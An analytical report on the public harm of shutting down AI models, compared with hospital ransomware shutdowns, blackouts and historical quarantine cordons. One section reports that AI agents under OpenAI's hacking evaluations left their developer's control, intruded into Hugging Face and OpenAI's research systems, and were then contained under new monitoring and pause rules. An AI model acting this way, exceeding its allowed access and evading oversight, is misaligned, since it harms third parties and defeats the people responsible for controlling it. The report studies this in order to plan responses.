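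Substitutes seem to have worked nearly as well for office work too. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on business cases and reports that Fable 5's overall results were nearly indistinguishable from those of Sonnet 4.6, a smaller Anthropic model.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for attorneys on Anthropic's models, described a far worse loss. The company, which has Canadian developers working from Canada, sued the government and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, as quoted by The Next Web (2026). This description is hard to accept at face value, because Anthropic's other models remained available and Legion's rivals had also lost Fable 5. But if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Legion's Canadian developers would have lost the model while competitors with all-American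 teams kept it. A more selective shutdown harms fewer people but can leave them worse off than a general one would.

Most of the public objections concerned cyber defenders. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners using an earlier Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that about 150 more organizations were joining. These organizations maintain software that many people use, so a delay in their work could harm people with no connection to Anthropic. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that an order meant to stop attackers had hurt defenders and given them no warning or transition period.

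Katie Moussouris, a security expert, had read the research behind the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had asked the models to "fix this code" and then, over several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders do this every day, and she argued that removing the ability would make a model worse at defense.

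She also signed an open letter with dozens of other experts. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signers argued that models like Mythos are not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Fable 5 was notorious for refusing basic defensive tasks. These are strong objections to the order, but they also imply that it harmed defenders less, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to them as easily as attackers can. Defenders using Mythos 5 had the most to lose, since it had fewer safeguards and Anthropic considered it better at this work than any other model. The critics did not count the flaws that went unrepaired or the attacks that succeeded as a result, so the size of the harm remains a matter of expert opinion.

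### When agents did leave their developer's control

The intrusion into Hugging Face the next month was a real loss of control, but containing it interrupted fewer customers. It began while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities, and the agents also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face.

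The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research prototype. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it (OpenAI, 2026). *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this as quarantining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI states that the events did not affect customer data or the functioning and availability of its products.

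Stopping the prototype delayed OpenAI's research at significant cost but did not disrupt users, mainly because the prototype had no customers. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI had announced in late June that it was releasing GPT-5.6 to selected partners. OpenAI reports no interruption to its products, so it appears to have stopped only the runs in which the model misbehaved and left it available to customers.

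The developer in the hospital example faced the same choice and withdrew its model everywhere. A new test that OpenAI ran after the incident gives some support for a narrower withdrawal. In that test, models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls that ChatGPT uses. Without that result, a developer deciding during an incident would have to guess whether the customers' version was safe.

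Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes their programs use to log in. This is a nuisance for anyone who runs automated software, because a program with a revoked token fails until someone updates it. Hugging Face apologized for any disruption but did not describe a wider loss of service.

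Hugging Face's investigators ran into a more serious obstacle when commercial AI providers blocked their requests. They were using leading models over the internet to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting large quantities of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. With AI, the team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to vet a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident.

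People responding to a rogue AI can themselves depend on AI. If a developer or a government withdrew the most capable models during an attack, it might take away the tools that hospitals and utilities were using to find the intruder. That would increase the collateral harm and might also lead to further damage from the attack. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run its own model, but a small hospital generally would not. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives trusted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities, but an organization under attack may not have time to apply.

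### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

One of OpenAI's teams had seen early signs of the behavior in late May, and the company concedes that some of them should have triggered a response. It also found that if its current monitoring system had been running on those tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The monitors now page researchers and security engineers automatically, and the 30-minute limit applies to the most severe alerts. Responders must pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. OpenAI ultimately wants shutdown to be autonomous, which would remove the 30 minutes in which a person can object.

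This rule is sensible for a test or a training run, where a false alarm only wastes some computing time and researchers can start again. It would be much harder to defend for a service that patients rely on, because half an hour is often too short to prove that nothing is wrong, and most alarms about rare events are false. OpenAI presents the rule as part of its response to an incident in its research systems and does not specify whether it would apply to customers. However, the related monitoring requirement for its most powerful models covers training, tests and every use in which the model operates tools. If the pause rule were extended in the same way, it would need an exception, or at least a warning, for services where an interruption is dangerous.

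### People attached to a particular AI

The programmers in Hua's study switched to a weaker model and kept working, but people attached to a particular AI may reject even a stronger replacement.

The early evidence comes from Replika, an AI companion app. In 2023 its maker removed erotic roleplay over concerns that children might encounter it. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), roughly half of the users had designated their companion as a romantic partner, and they received no notice of the change. The companions kept running, but the change still caused grief. Users described their companions as "lobotomized", and some reported suicidal thoughts.

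*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) used the update as a natural experiment. It hypothesized that users would feel their companion was no longer the same individual and would mourn it as they might a person. The study's best-known result, which *Alignment Is Not Enough* also cites, comes from a Replika forum with 60,000 members, where posts about mental health rose from 0.13% of all posts before the update to 0.65% after.

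A fivefold rise is meaningful, but it amounts to about five more posts in every thousand, and one distressed person can write many posts. The forum also attracts the most committed users, so the figures cannot show what share of all Replika users suffered, or how badly. *AI Gossip* (2025) notes that the company eventually restored some of the features for paying users after the outcry.

Users of a general-purpose model reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" after the first removal. The study's examples were chosen for clarity, so they don't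 show how common this reaction was.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded a larger sample of 1,482 posts from the protest hashtag #keep4o and found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in only 402 of them (27%). In 93 posts (6.3%), users expressed both attachment and a practical dependence. Some had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, and one called its removal without notice a huge blow to business.

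For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, covering both withdrawals, and used a language model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users wrote about relationships they had built up over time, whether the replacement was adequate, and whether OpenAI had decided fairly. Wu concludes that a technical successor does not necessarily replace the old model effectively for the people who used it.

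Both studies sampled people who were already campaigning, so they missed anyone who switched to GPT-5 without complaint or suffered in private. The posts also cannot establish whether the new model was really colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and suggests reading the protest as grief at losing a model rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. If that is right, a developer could not prevent the harm by making the successor equally empathetic.

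A companion that disappears altogether may be a greater loss. Wu describes an earlier study by Banks of the Soulmate AI shutdown, which some users saw as a technical deletion and others as the death of a person. None of this research measures clinical harm in a representative group, so it cannot show how many people a large shutdown would hurt in this way, but it does give reason to include them when estimating the harm. OpenAI reversed its first withdrawal of GPT-4o under pressure from user protests. A company that had to withdraw a popular rogue model could face the same pressure, and giving in would be far more dangerous.

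### How the stoppages compare

The cases differ in who lost service, how much warning they had, how long the loss lasted and what they could use instead.

| Stoppage | Who lost service | Notice to users | Duration | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's roleplay, 2023 | Users of that feature | None | Until a partial return for paying users | The same companion, altered |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | ChatGPT users who preferred it | None, according to users | Until OpenAI reversed the decision | GPT-5 |
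| GPT-4o, February 2026 | ChatGPT users who preferred it | About two weeks | Permanent | Newer models |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All users of both models | None | 14 days for some Mythos 5 partners, 19 for most users | Other Anthropic models and competitors' |
| OpenAI's research agents, July 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | None | Over a month for some work | Customers did not need one |

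The two withdrawals of GPT-4o come closest to testing whether advance notice helps, because users lost the same model first without warning and then with two weeks' notice. Users still protested the second time. But the second withdrawal was permanent, which might have made it worse regardless of notice, and Wu did not measure the same people's distress both times. Notice helps most when people can use the time to make other arrangements. A business can move its work to another model in two weeks, but someone who misses a particular companion may have no substitute.

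The length of a suspension is also harder to predict than the table suggests. Nobody knew on June 12 that this one would last 19 days. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible. That was little help to a company like Legion in deciding whether to rebuild its product around another model, which would be wasted effort if the service returned in a week, or wait, which could be ruinous if the suspension lasted a year.

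How long people had used a model before its withdrawal probably mattered more than any of these. People had used GPT-4o for well over a year, but Fable 5 for only three days, which was too short to redesign their work around it or lose the skill of working without it. Stopping a system early therefore harms its users less, which is a reason to resolve doubts about a model before hospitals and companies build on it. The mild effects of the June suspension are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer had to withdraw a model that hospitals and companies had relied on for years.

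OpenAI could stop particular runs because it knew which ones they were, while Anthropic had to disconnect everyone because it did not know which users were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that during the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. A developer that wanted to spare hospitals in a shutdown would similarly have to find out which accounts serve patients, including those of software companies that build its model into hospital products.

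## What happens to the public when essential systems go down?

The programmers who lost Fable 5 went back to a model they had been using the week before, but a hospital that loses its patient records or a household that loses electricity rarely has as good a fallback. The closest precedents for containing a rogue AI are cyberattacks in which operators shut down their own systems to stop an intruder, because the shutdown itself causes part of the disruption.

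### Operators that switched off their own systems

At 1 a.m. on Friday, May 14, 2021, criminals set off ransomware inside the Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides Ireland's public health services. Ransomware encrypts files so that nobody can use them, and the criminals then demand money for the key. By 2:50 a.m. hospitals were reporting locked systems. Under its critical incident process, the HSE switched off all its IT systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet. This removed the attackers' access, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review for the HSE's board. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports that it also made every HSE system unavailable, encrypted or not, at about 4,000 sites.

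Staff immediately lost patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. They wrote on paper and reached each other by mobile phone and fax. Radiation treatment stopped at five centers. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* lists only five public centers in the country, so urgent patients had to go to private hospitals. X-ray machines still worked, but doctors could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital.

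About a week after the attack, the criminals released a decryption key. PwC thinks recovery would very likely have taken considerably longer without it. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its 1,087 applications after a month, and it took 130 days to restore 1,075 of them. Some of the delay came from checking hospitals where investigators had found signs of the attackers. They had to confirm that a hospital's systems were clean before it could reconnect, first to internal systems, then to limited internet, and finally to normal internet. The response had also started slowly because the HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first.

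Beaumont Hospital and the Department of Health, which were connected to the HSE's network, avoided most of this. Their monitoring detected the intruders before the ransomware ran, and both blocked them in time to prevent widespread encryption. The department still shut down some services as a precaution, but it had email back in six days. The HSE had also received several warnings during the eight weeks the attackers were inside its systems, but it had not opened an investigation.

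A week before the Irish attack, Colonial Pipeline had made a similar choice when it shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The ransomware was on the company's business computers, and Colonial wanted to keep it away from the equipment that ran the pipeline. Chief executive Joseph Blount told the Senate that an employee found a ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, a control-room supervisor ordered a stop, and all 5,500 miles of pipeline were shut by 6:10. The company began restarting five days later. By then drivers were panic buying, and filling stations across the Southeast had run out of fuel. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator alleged that Colonial had failed to plan adequately for a manual shutdown and restart, and that this had contributed to the national disruption.

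In February 2024, UnitedHealth Group disconnected its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. Chief executive Andrew Witty told Congress that the company did this as soon as it discovered ransomware, to stop it from spreading. Doctors and nurses could still treat patients, but many providers could not bill for care, and pharmacies struggled to check whether insurance would cover a patient's drugs. In an American Hospital Association survey the next month, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care. Pharmacy services largely recovered within weeks, but parts of the claims business took months.

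All three operators stopped their systems within hours but needed days or months to restore them. PwC found that the disruption in Ireland was far greater and longer than the HSE had initially expected, so the HSE ordered the shutdown without knowing how long it would disrupt patients' care.

### Deaths in hospitals under attack

When PwC's review came out, HSE chief executive Paul Reid told reporters that nothing suggested the attack had killed any patients, The Irish Times reported in *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. The best evidence that such outages can kill comes from the United States, where there have been enough of them to study statistically.

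Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked a database of ransomware attacks to the claims records of traditional Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. The records run from 2016 to 2021. In that time, 74 attacks affected 163 hospitals, according to the working paper that preceded the published article, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*

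When ransomware hit a hospital, the number of patients fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In the working paper, emergency departments received 26% fewer patients by ambulance, and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients.

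A hospital that turns ambulances away treats a different mix of patients, so simply comparing death rates before and during an attack could mislead. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have affected who was admitted. These patients are sicker than average because people with long stays are more likely to be there on any given day. To allow for this, the researchers compared them with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before the attack, then subtracted the same difference at similar hospitals that were not attacked. Those hospitals were in the same state but a different hospital market, so they would not have received the diverted patients.

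Neprash and colleagues report in their appendix that, by this method, an attack raised the death rate among patients already in the hospital by 1.27 percentage points, about a third of the average rate of 3.7%. That is about 13 more deaths for every 1,000 patients in bed when the attack began. The standard error of 0.44 points implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 21 more deaths per 1,000. A second comparison, with hospitals that ransomware hit at least five weeks later, gave an increase of 1.40 points.

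Adjusting for the patients' age, chronic illnesses and type of admission hardly changes the estimate, but other results make it less certain. Without the two largest attacks, the first comparison gives 1.15 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The working paper, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, had estimated only 0.77 points (P = 0.07). It also found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in the hospital might have died within weeks anyway, or the many other deaths in that longer period might make an effect of this size hard to detect.

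*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies from 13 countries, cites a study that estimates a total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or about one a month. The estimate excludes everyone not covered by traditional Medicare.

Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already admitted to neighboring hospitals. But another study in the review followed people whose hearts had stopped outside a hospital and who were taken to hospitals near one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%, though these percentages are imprecise because one attack produces few such cases. The two findings are compatible because a neighboring hospital can care for the patients already on its wards and still be too crowded to treat a new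 emergency quickly.

### Did the attack or the shutdown do the harm?

In the ransomware study, exposure begins on the day a hospital discovers the attack. On that day the ransomware locks some systems, technicians disconnect others, and managers may start diverting ambulances. Claims records show when a patient died but not why a computer was off, so the estimate combines the harm from the attack with the harm from the defense. The defense can account for much of the total. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes an American case from October 2020 in which malware encrypted more than 1,300 servers and the hospital network's own technicians shut down all network access to secure the main site. As a result, staff lost access to medical records, imaging, phones and email.

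To separate the harm caused by the attack from the harm caused by the defense, researchers would need hospitals that lost their systems only because of the defense. Some Irish hospitals came close. The Comptroller and Auditor General describes a group of voluntary hospitals, which are publicly funded but run independently, whose own systems were generally unaffected. Their main problems arose because the HSE had removed access to national systems, which makes this collateral harm in the strict sense. At other hospitals, the ransomware had encrypted the local systems, and switching off computers that are already unusable does little further harm to patients. No study has compared deaths in the two groups, and the auditor's recovery timeline covers only 17 hospitals, probably too few to detect a difference.

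The benefit of the Irish shutdown is equally uncertain. PwC lists malware that spreads by itself among the features that would have made the attack worse. This suggests that the malware was not copying itself from hospital to hospital, and that the shutdown mainly stopped the criminals from continuing by hand. The HSE could not have known this at three in the morning. Developers who find a rogue agent on their servers may have to decide with just as little information about how it spreads.

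Defensive measures can also do harm long after service returns. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* describes a study of hospitals that had suffered data breaches, where the death rate among heart attack patients rose in the following months and years. The study attributed the increase to security changes the hospitals made afterward rather than to the hackers. An extra login step could plausibly delay urgent treatment, though breached hospitals may also differ from others in ways that affect their death rates.

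In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed Windows computers around the world. A study in JAMA Network Open estimated the effect on American hospitals by regularly probing the internet-facing parts of their networks. It found disruption at at least 759 hospitals, and over a fifth of the observed outages involved services for patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, could not open its patient records and canceled all non-urgent visits but kept emergency care running, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. One supplier's mistake can therefore disrupt hundreds of hospitals, but the study did not measure what happened to patients, so an estimate of deaths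 from an outage alone is still missing.

The combined estimate is still useful for planning, because a nurse loses access to a patient's records whether criminals lock them or the hospital disconnects them. The ransomware figures are therefore a reasonable first guess at the danger of cutting off all of a hospital's systems, even though they don't show how much of the danger in past attacks came from the response.

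### When the power fails

Cutting the electricity is the most drastic local measure for containing a rogue AI, and blackouts are the closest evidence of how it would affect the public. In August 2003, a blackout from New York City to Ontario affected 55 million people. Temperatures in the city were in the 90s Fahrenheit when it began, and many areas had no power for days, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. In *Lights Out* (2012), Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that accidental deaths in the city rose by 122% and deaths from other causes by 25%, for a total of about 90 additional deaths. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues link an increase in emergency calls for breathing and heart problems to the failure of respiratory devices.

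The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was shorter and came in mild weather. Power failed at 12:33 p.m. and stayed off for around ten hours. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week anyway, allowing for temperature, season, holidays and the Covid pandemic. In Spain they found 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a 95% credible interval of 28 to 300. Nearly all the excess came on the two days after the blackout, and women aged 85 or over accounted for 98 of the 167. They found no clear increase in Portugal.

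The Spanish estimate is less certain than it looks. Over the whole week, the excess shrank to 72, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Including days that the blackout barely affected also makes the estimate noisier. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and estimated a similar excess, 147, but their interval included zero. They also checked 161 other days from the same weeks of spring in six years, and the three-day excess was larger on 11 of them. Unlike Konstantinoudis and Riou, they found most of the excess among people aged 65 to 84. The blackout probably killed more people than officials counted, but the number could be anywhere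 from a few dozen to 300.

### Who is hurt first, and who is hurt later

Straw and colleagues identify two groups of patients at particular risk from a cyberattack. Some have an emergency, such as a stroke, in which a delay of minutes or hours can determine the outcome. Others depend on digital systems to stay well and can decline quickly without them. A person with diabetes may lose access to a glucose sensor, become seriously ill, and then arrive at an emergency department disrupted by the same attack.

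The second kind of harm takes longer to appear. Unless otherwise cited, the examples below come from the review by Straw and colleagues.

| Time without the system | Who is most at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | People with strokes, heart attacks or major injuries, and users of electric breathing equipment | A hospital worker reported a four-hour delay in a blood test for heart attacks |
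| Days | People who need infusions, regular prescriptions or home monitoring | Visits to one cancer service's infusion center initially fell by 63% |
| Weeks | People starting or partway through radiotherapy | Fewer than ten patients at a US hospital waited two weeks to start treatment, according to *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* |
| Months | People waiting for screening or planned surgery | After an attack in New Zealand, 25% more patients were waiting four months for elective surgery |

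More of these groups are affected as an outage continues, but the harm need not rise in proportion to the outage's length. Emergency patients face the greatest danger at the beginning, when staff are still looking for paper forms. Later, staff get better at working without computers, and ambulances know where else to go. But each treatment session a cancer patient misses gives the tumor more time to grow, and someone on a battery-powered home ventilator may be safe for hours and then suddenly in danger. None of these studies provides a reliable count of deaths for each additional day, the figure a responder would most need when deciding whether to extend a shutdown.

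Where people live and how much money they have also matter. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and in some neighborhoods nearly 17% do. Neighborhoods with more of these households also have higher poverty rates, according to the Health Department. In the ransomware working paper, the death rate among Black patients already in the hospital rose by about 2.2 percentage points, well above the increase for all patients. Rural patients have fewer alternatives. A study cited by Straw and colleagues found that the nearest working hospital was four to seven times as far away, in distance and travel time, when the hospital under attack was rural rather than urban.

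### Why official counts miss deaths

Officials tend to count deaths with an obvious link to the outage. Four of the eight confirmed deaths in the Iberian blackout involved hazards such as generator fumes and candle fires. If an 88-year-old woman dies of heart failure two days after an outage kept her home nurse from reaching her, the death certificate will probably list heart failure without mentioning the outage.

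Outages also make it harder to count the people they harm. Hospital staff usually report safety incidents through the same computer system that a cyberattack disables. In Spain, the blackout interrupted death notifications to the national monitoring system for several days, though the final counts were complete. Some hospital workers wrote on Reddit that they had been discouraged from reporting problems and feared for their jobs. Other harms appear too late for anyone to connect them to the outage. One patient's relative said that a follow-up scan was canceled and doctors then missed the return of the patient's lung cancer.

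Even careful staff could miss an increase in deaths as large as the one Neprash and colleagues found. Suppose a hospital has 200 older inpatients when an attack begins. At the usual rate of 3.7%, seven or eight would die in the hospital. The attack would add two or three deaths, but the total often varies that much by chance. Every death would have a medical explanation, and the hospital could honestly report no sign that the attack had killed anyone. The same may be true of the HSE's statement in 2021. The Comptroller and Auditor General concluded that the long-term effect on patient care had not been determined, and Covid was also causing cancellations, which made its effects hard to separate from those of the attack.

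Collecting more stories does not show how often these harms happen. Straw and colleagues compiled 316 examples of harm, 184 of them from Reddit posts that a clinician had checked for relevance. Their collection is valuable for showing what can go wrong, such as a broken door lock that keeps staff from a dying patient, but few of the old and very ill patients who suffer most are likely to post on Reddit.

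### How much of this applies to AI

Withdrawing an AI model from a hospital today would do much less damage than ransomware does. In the twelve-hospital case, the midnight shutdown removes triage suggestions and automated drug checks but leaves the records, laboratories, scanners and phones. The most relevant evidence concerns missing safeguards. In Ireland, paper forms did not prompt staff for required information, and the Comptroller and Auditor General thinks some of it may have gone unrecorded. Straw and colleagues cite a finding that staff who missed a patient's allergy on admission during an attack were unlikely to catch it later on the ward. A pharmacist working without the model could make a similar mistake, though nobody has measured how many patients this would harm.

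If the developer then closed the data center that holds the hospitals' records, the ransomware estimate would become more relevant. Suppose each of the twelve hospitals has 200 inpatients and loses all its systems. An increase of 1.27 percentage points among 2,400 patients would mean about 30 additional deaths (confidence interval about 10 to 51). This is probably too high for an ordinary mix of patients, because the estimate comes from Medicare patients and most hospitals also treat younger people. But the figure leaves out people who fall ill after the shutdown begins. It still gives the decision-maker a rough value for C, the collateral harm in the earlier formula, to replace the invented numbers used so far.

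That calculation also depends on other hospitals being able to help. The American hospitals in the ransomware study could send ambulances to nearby hospitals whose computers still worked, and Ireland could send cancer patients to private clinics. When a single supplier serves hundreds of hospitals, as CrowdStrike did, nearby hospitals may lose service too. Withdrawing a widely used AI model would cause this kind of outage, so estimates based on local attacks could understate the harm, even if each hospital lost only a few tools.

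In other ways an AI shutdown should be easier to recover from. The developer still has a working copy of the model and doesn't need a decryption key from criminals to restart it. The developer may also be able to keep serving hospitals while cutting off everyone else, or to give notice, as California's utilities do before planned power shutoffs. Confirming that a restart is safe would be the slow part. Irish hospitals waited while investigators checked their systems for traces of known criminal software. Investigators looking for an agent that had hidden copies of itself might not know what traces to look for.

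Deaths in blackouts are relevant if responders disconnect a site in a way that destabilizes the grid, or deliberately cut power to a wider area. The people in most danger would then be those with medical equipment at home, whether or not they had ever used AI. These deaths have little bearing on a decision to withdraw a model, because losing a chatbot does not expose its users to the hazards of a power cut, such as generators run indoors.

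Past attacks also support the worry that staff lose skills they no longer practice. PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service best able to keep treating patients were arguably those that still relied on paper records. In one study that Straw and colleagues reviewed, junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled to switch to paper.

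## What happened to people inside quarantine cordons?

A cordon is a boundary that people may not cross, drawn around an area to stop a disease from spreading. The officials who draw it choose to burden the people inside for the sake of those outside, much as a government would if it ordered the shutdown of an AI model that hospitals use. A hospital computer failure is different because usually nobody has decided which patients should bear the loss. Five outbreaks between 1665 and 2020 provide evidence of how people fared after officials imposed cordons.

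### Eyam, 1665–66

Plague reached Eyam, a village in Derbyshire, England, in September 1665. *A Dreadful Heritage* (Wallis, 2005) recounts the story that now draws tens of thousands of visitors a year. The disease came from London in a box of old clothes for the village tailor. In June 1666 the rector, William Mompesson, persuaded the villagers to close off the village so that the plague would not reach neighboring parishes. The Earl of Devonshire arranged for supplies at the boundary, and the villagers left payment in streams or in pools of vinegar to keep it from carrying the infection. Nobody would leave until the plague was over, and 259 of the 330 inhabitants died.

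Wallis calls this story largely a fiction, written mostly more than a century later by poets, novelists and local historians. The story gets the number of deaths about right but greatly understates the village's population. *COVID-19 and the ethics of quarantine* reports that 257 of about 700 villagers died, which is a little over a third rather than nearly four fifths. Most families had no deaths.

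It is also doubtful that the villagers isolated themselves by choice. The direct evidence is mainly three letters by Mompesson, a later copy of the parish register, and the graves. Wallis cites the historian Paul Slack, who pointed out that several parishes and towns faced similar controls in this period in exchange for food. Eyam was a poor mining parish that relied on imported food more than many villages did, so its neighbors could have forced such a bargain on it.

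Even in the traditional account, the isolation began eight months into the epidemic, so people had plenty of time to leave. Mompesson had already sent his children to Yorkshire. Plague killed someone in 43% of the 51 households that paid tax on a single hearth, compared with one of the six that had more hearths. Wallis suggests that the better-off may have fled, though six households are too few to establish this. Eyam is therefore poor evidence that people will freely accept a cordon. Poor villagers may instead have given up their freedom of movement to get food.

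### The Chinatowns of Honolulu and San Francisco, 1900

Honolulu's board of health responded to plague by cordoning off the Chinese quarter and burning buildings it considered infected. In January 1900 one of the fires spread, destroyed most of the district and left thousands of people homeless. That March, a Chinese laborer died in a San Francisco hotel basement and an autopsy suggested plague. The city's Chinese residents already knew what had happened in Honolulu. The city put a cordon around Chinatown, and residents hid their sick and dead from the authorities.

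A court ruled against the city's measures in May, but the board of health tried again. On May 29, citing nine plague deaths, it ordered an immediate quarantine of 12 blocks where more than 10,000 people lived. City officials talked about razing the district, according to *The board of health burned down a section of the city’s Chinatown*.

The quarantine line ran behind certain houses to leave out people who were not Chinese, although the official boundary followed the streets. Jew Ho, who kept a grocery at 926 Stockton Street, lost all his customers from outside the cordon and sued on behalf of the Chinese residents. He also complained that the city kept out their doctors but let other residents see any doctor they liked.

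On June 15 a federal judge ended the cordon in *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (Morrow, 1900). He found that it could not achieve its purpose. Health officers ordinarily isolate an infected house to expose as few people as possible, but this cordon shut 10,000 people in together and let them mix, although two or three of the blocks had not had a single suspected case. He also found that the cordon was discriminatory. Quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, he wrote that the city had applied its rule "with an evil eye and an unequal hand", which violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

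Morrow doubted that there was any plague in San Francisco, and he was wrong. But he left the medical question to the board and allowed it to quarantine any particular place it believed to be infected. His ruling still stands even though the danger was real, because he objected to a boundary that was too wide and that followed race.

On June 16, the day after the ruling, several Chinese residents tried to travel by ship to other parts of California. They could not get passage without a certificate from the federal quarantine officer, according to a later decision in *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (1900).

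### West Point, Monrovia, 2014

By August 15, 2014, Liberia had reported 826 Ebola cases and 455 deaths, and the true numbers were higher, according to *Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease from Exotic Infection to Global Health Priority* (Arwady, Hunter and colleagues, 2015). The government had opened a holding center for patients in a school in West Point, a crowded slum in the capital, without the residents' consent, and many of them feared it was bringing the disease to them. *Liberia's Military Tries to Remedy Tension Over Ebola Quarantine* (MacDougall, 2015) reports that some residents ransacked the center a few days later. Seventeen patients fled, and people carried off mattresses and blankets that might have been infectious, according to *Calm After Ebola Storm* (WGBH, 2014).

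On August 20, residents woke up behind barricades, and nobody had asked for their consent. The government planned to keep them there for 21 days, the longest that Ebola symptoms take to appear. Time put the population at about 80,000 and reported that the World Health Organization's representative had warned that quarantine would work only if the community consented.

The neighborhood's commissioner tried to leave with her family on the first morning, with help from the security forces. Residents rioted, and soldiers fired live rounds. Shakie Kamara, a boy of 15 or 16, was hit in the legs and bled to death at a time when Ebola had overwhelmed the city's main hospitals. The police commissioner did not explain until later that day that food would come. The Pulitzer Center reported that relatives passed food through the fence to hungry family members. A homeless 15-year-old told Time that he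 had paid a soldier the equivalent of $1.77 to let him through.

The government lifted the cordon after 10 days. The information minister defended it as an attempt to contain a possible outbreak, but in March 2015 President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf admitted that it had been a mistake and had created more tension. West Point's residents later won praise for organizing their own infection controls, which MacDougall credits with driving the virus out almost five months before the national epidemic ended.

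For *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* (2015), Pellecchia, Crestani and colleagues held focus groups with 432 people in Monrovia, including its West Point neighborhood, and in rural villages. They found that people under forced quarantine hid easily treatable illnesses and turned to informal drug sellers, who could move more easily than health workers. Neighbors called the quarantined people "Ebola People" although they had no symptoms and could not infect anyone.

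Near Mount Barclay, a local leader tried a milder approach than confinement with 52 people who had been in contact with two Ebola patients. They agreed to daily visits and temperature checks, and were otherwise free to work and buy food. This was easier to live with, but Pellecchia and colleagues did not measure whether it prevented infections as well as confinement would have. Stricter measures could also begin without soldiers. In the village of Mawah, officials explained Ebola to local leaders and sought their cooperation before imposing a community quarantine, according to *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission* (Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues, 2015).

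### Hubei, 2020

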